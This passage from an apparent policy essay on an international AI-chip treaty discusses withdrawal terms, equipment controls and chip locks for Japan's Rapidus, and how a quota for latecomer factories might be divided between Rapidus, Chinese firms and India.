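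That would be a strong deterrent, but a government that had decided to break out would have little reason to obey it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the clause goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and that the sanctions on North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty did not stop its weapons programme. Notice periods can also fail in a fast-moving field. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, because someone outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about that time and members might need to respond.

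A more practical approach is to give outsiders some control over the equipment. A treaty body could share ownership of Rapidus's machines with the Japanese state agency that leases them to the company, and foreign suppliers could deliver only a few months' worth of spare parts at a time. Scher and colleagues also mention chips with built-in locks that would stop them working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Locks would help control chips that Rapidus had already sold, but not those it made after Japan withdrew from the treaty and the inspectors left.

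### If China asks for the same terms

A rule written for Rapidus would attract other applicants, most importantly China, whose claim to be a latecomer is in some ways stronger than Japan's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that US export controls stop Chinese firms from using foreign factories such as TSMC's to make advanced AI chips, so they have to use less advanced plants at home. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's best AI chip performed about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. China could argue that its baseline is low because of the US export controls.

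A construction allowance would apply to any unfinished Chinese plant that met its conditions, and Chinese claims could easily be larger than Rapidus's. Suppose the parties set aside 5 units for all latecomers, and Rapidus asks for 3 while Chinese companies ask for 12. If the parties divide the 5 units in proportion to the requests, the Chinese companies get 4 and Rapidus gets 1, enough for a third of its factory.

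If no country could claim more than 3 units, Japan and China would each get 2.5 of the 5, which would protect most of Rapidus's output and limit what China gained. A size threshold like Iceland's would probably exclude China, because China already makes a significant number of AI chips. But China would have a veto under the MIRI draft, and it would be unlikely to approve a rule that let an American ally expand but excluded Chinese companies. Naming Rapidus in the text would be worse, because it would invite the complaint that followed India's nuclear waiver, that friends get exceptions to rules most countries have to follow.

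The most likely outcome is that the United States accepts some Chinese growth in exchange for China accepting Rapidus. Under the equipment clause, neither side could approve a transfer alone, so each could withhold approval to bargain with the other. The United States might readily grant China a quota as long as American export controls kept the best machines out of China. Chinese negotiators would see that too, and would ask for the machines as well as the quota, which American officials have spent years trying to prevent.

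Other applicants would be easier to handle. India has attracted investment in chip factories, but the Elcano Royal Institute does not think India has cutting-edge capability at any critical stage of the supply chain. If the allowance covered only advanced production lines with machines installed by a past date, India would probably have no lines that qualified. It would have the same grievance as every country that started too late, but its larger market would give it more leverage than most.

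No negotiation currently exists in which anyone could make these claims. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. But according to Hsiao, the executive whose call for a slowdown prompted much of the debate has conceded that a limit the United States and China could verify may not be achievable.
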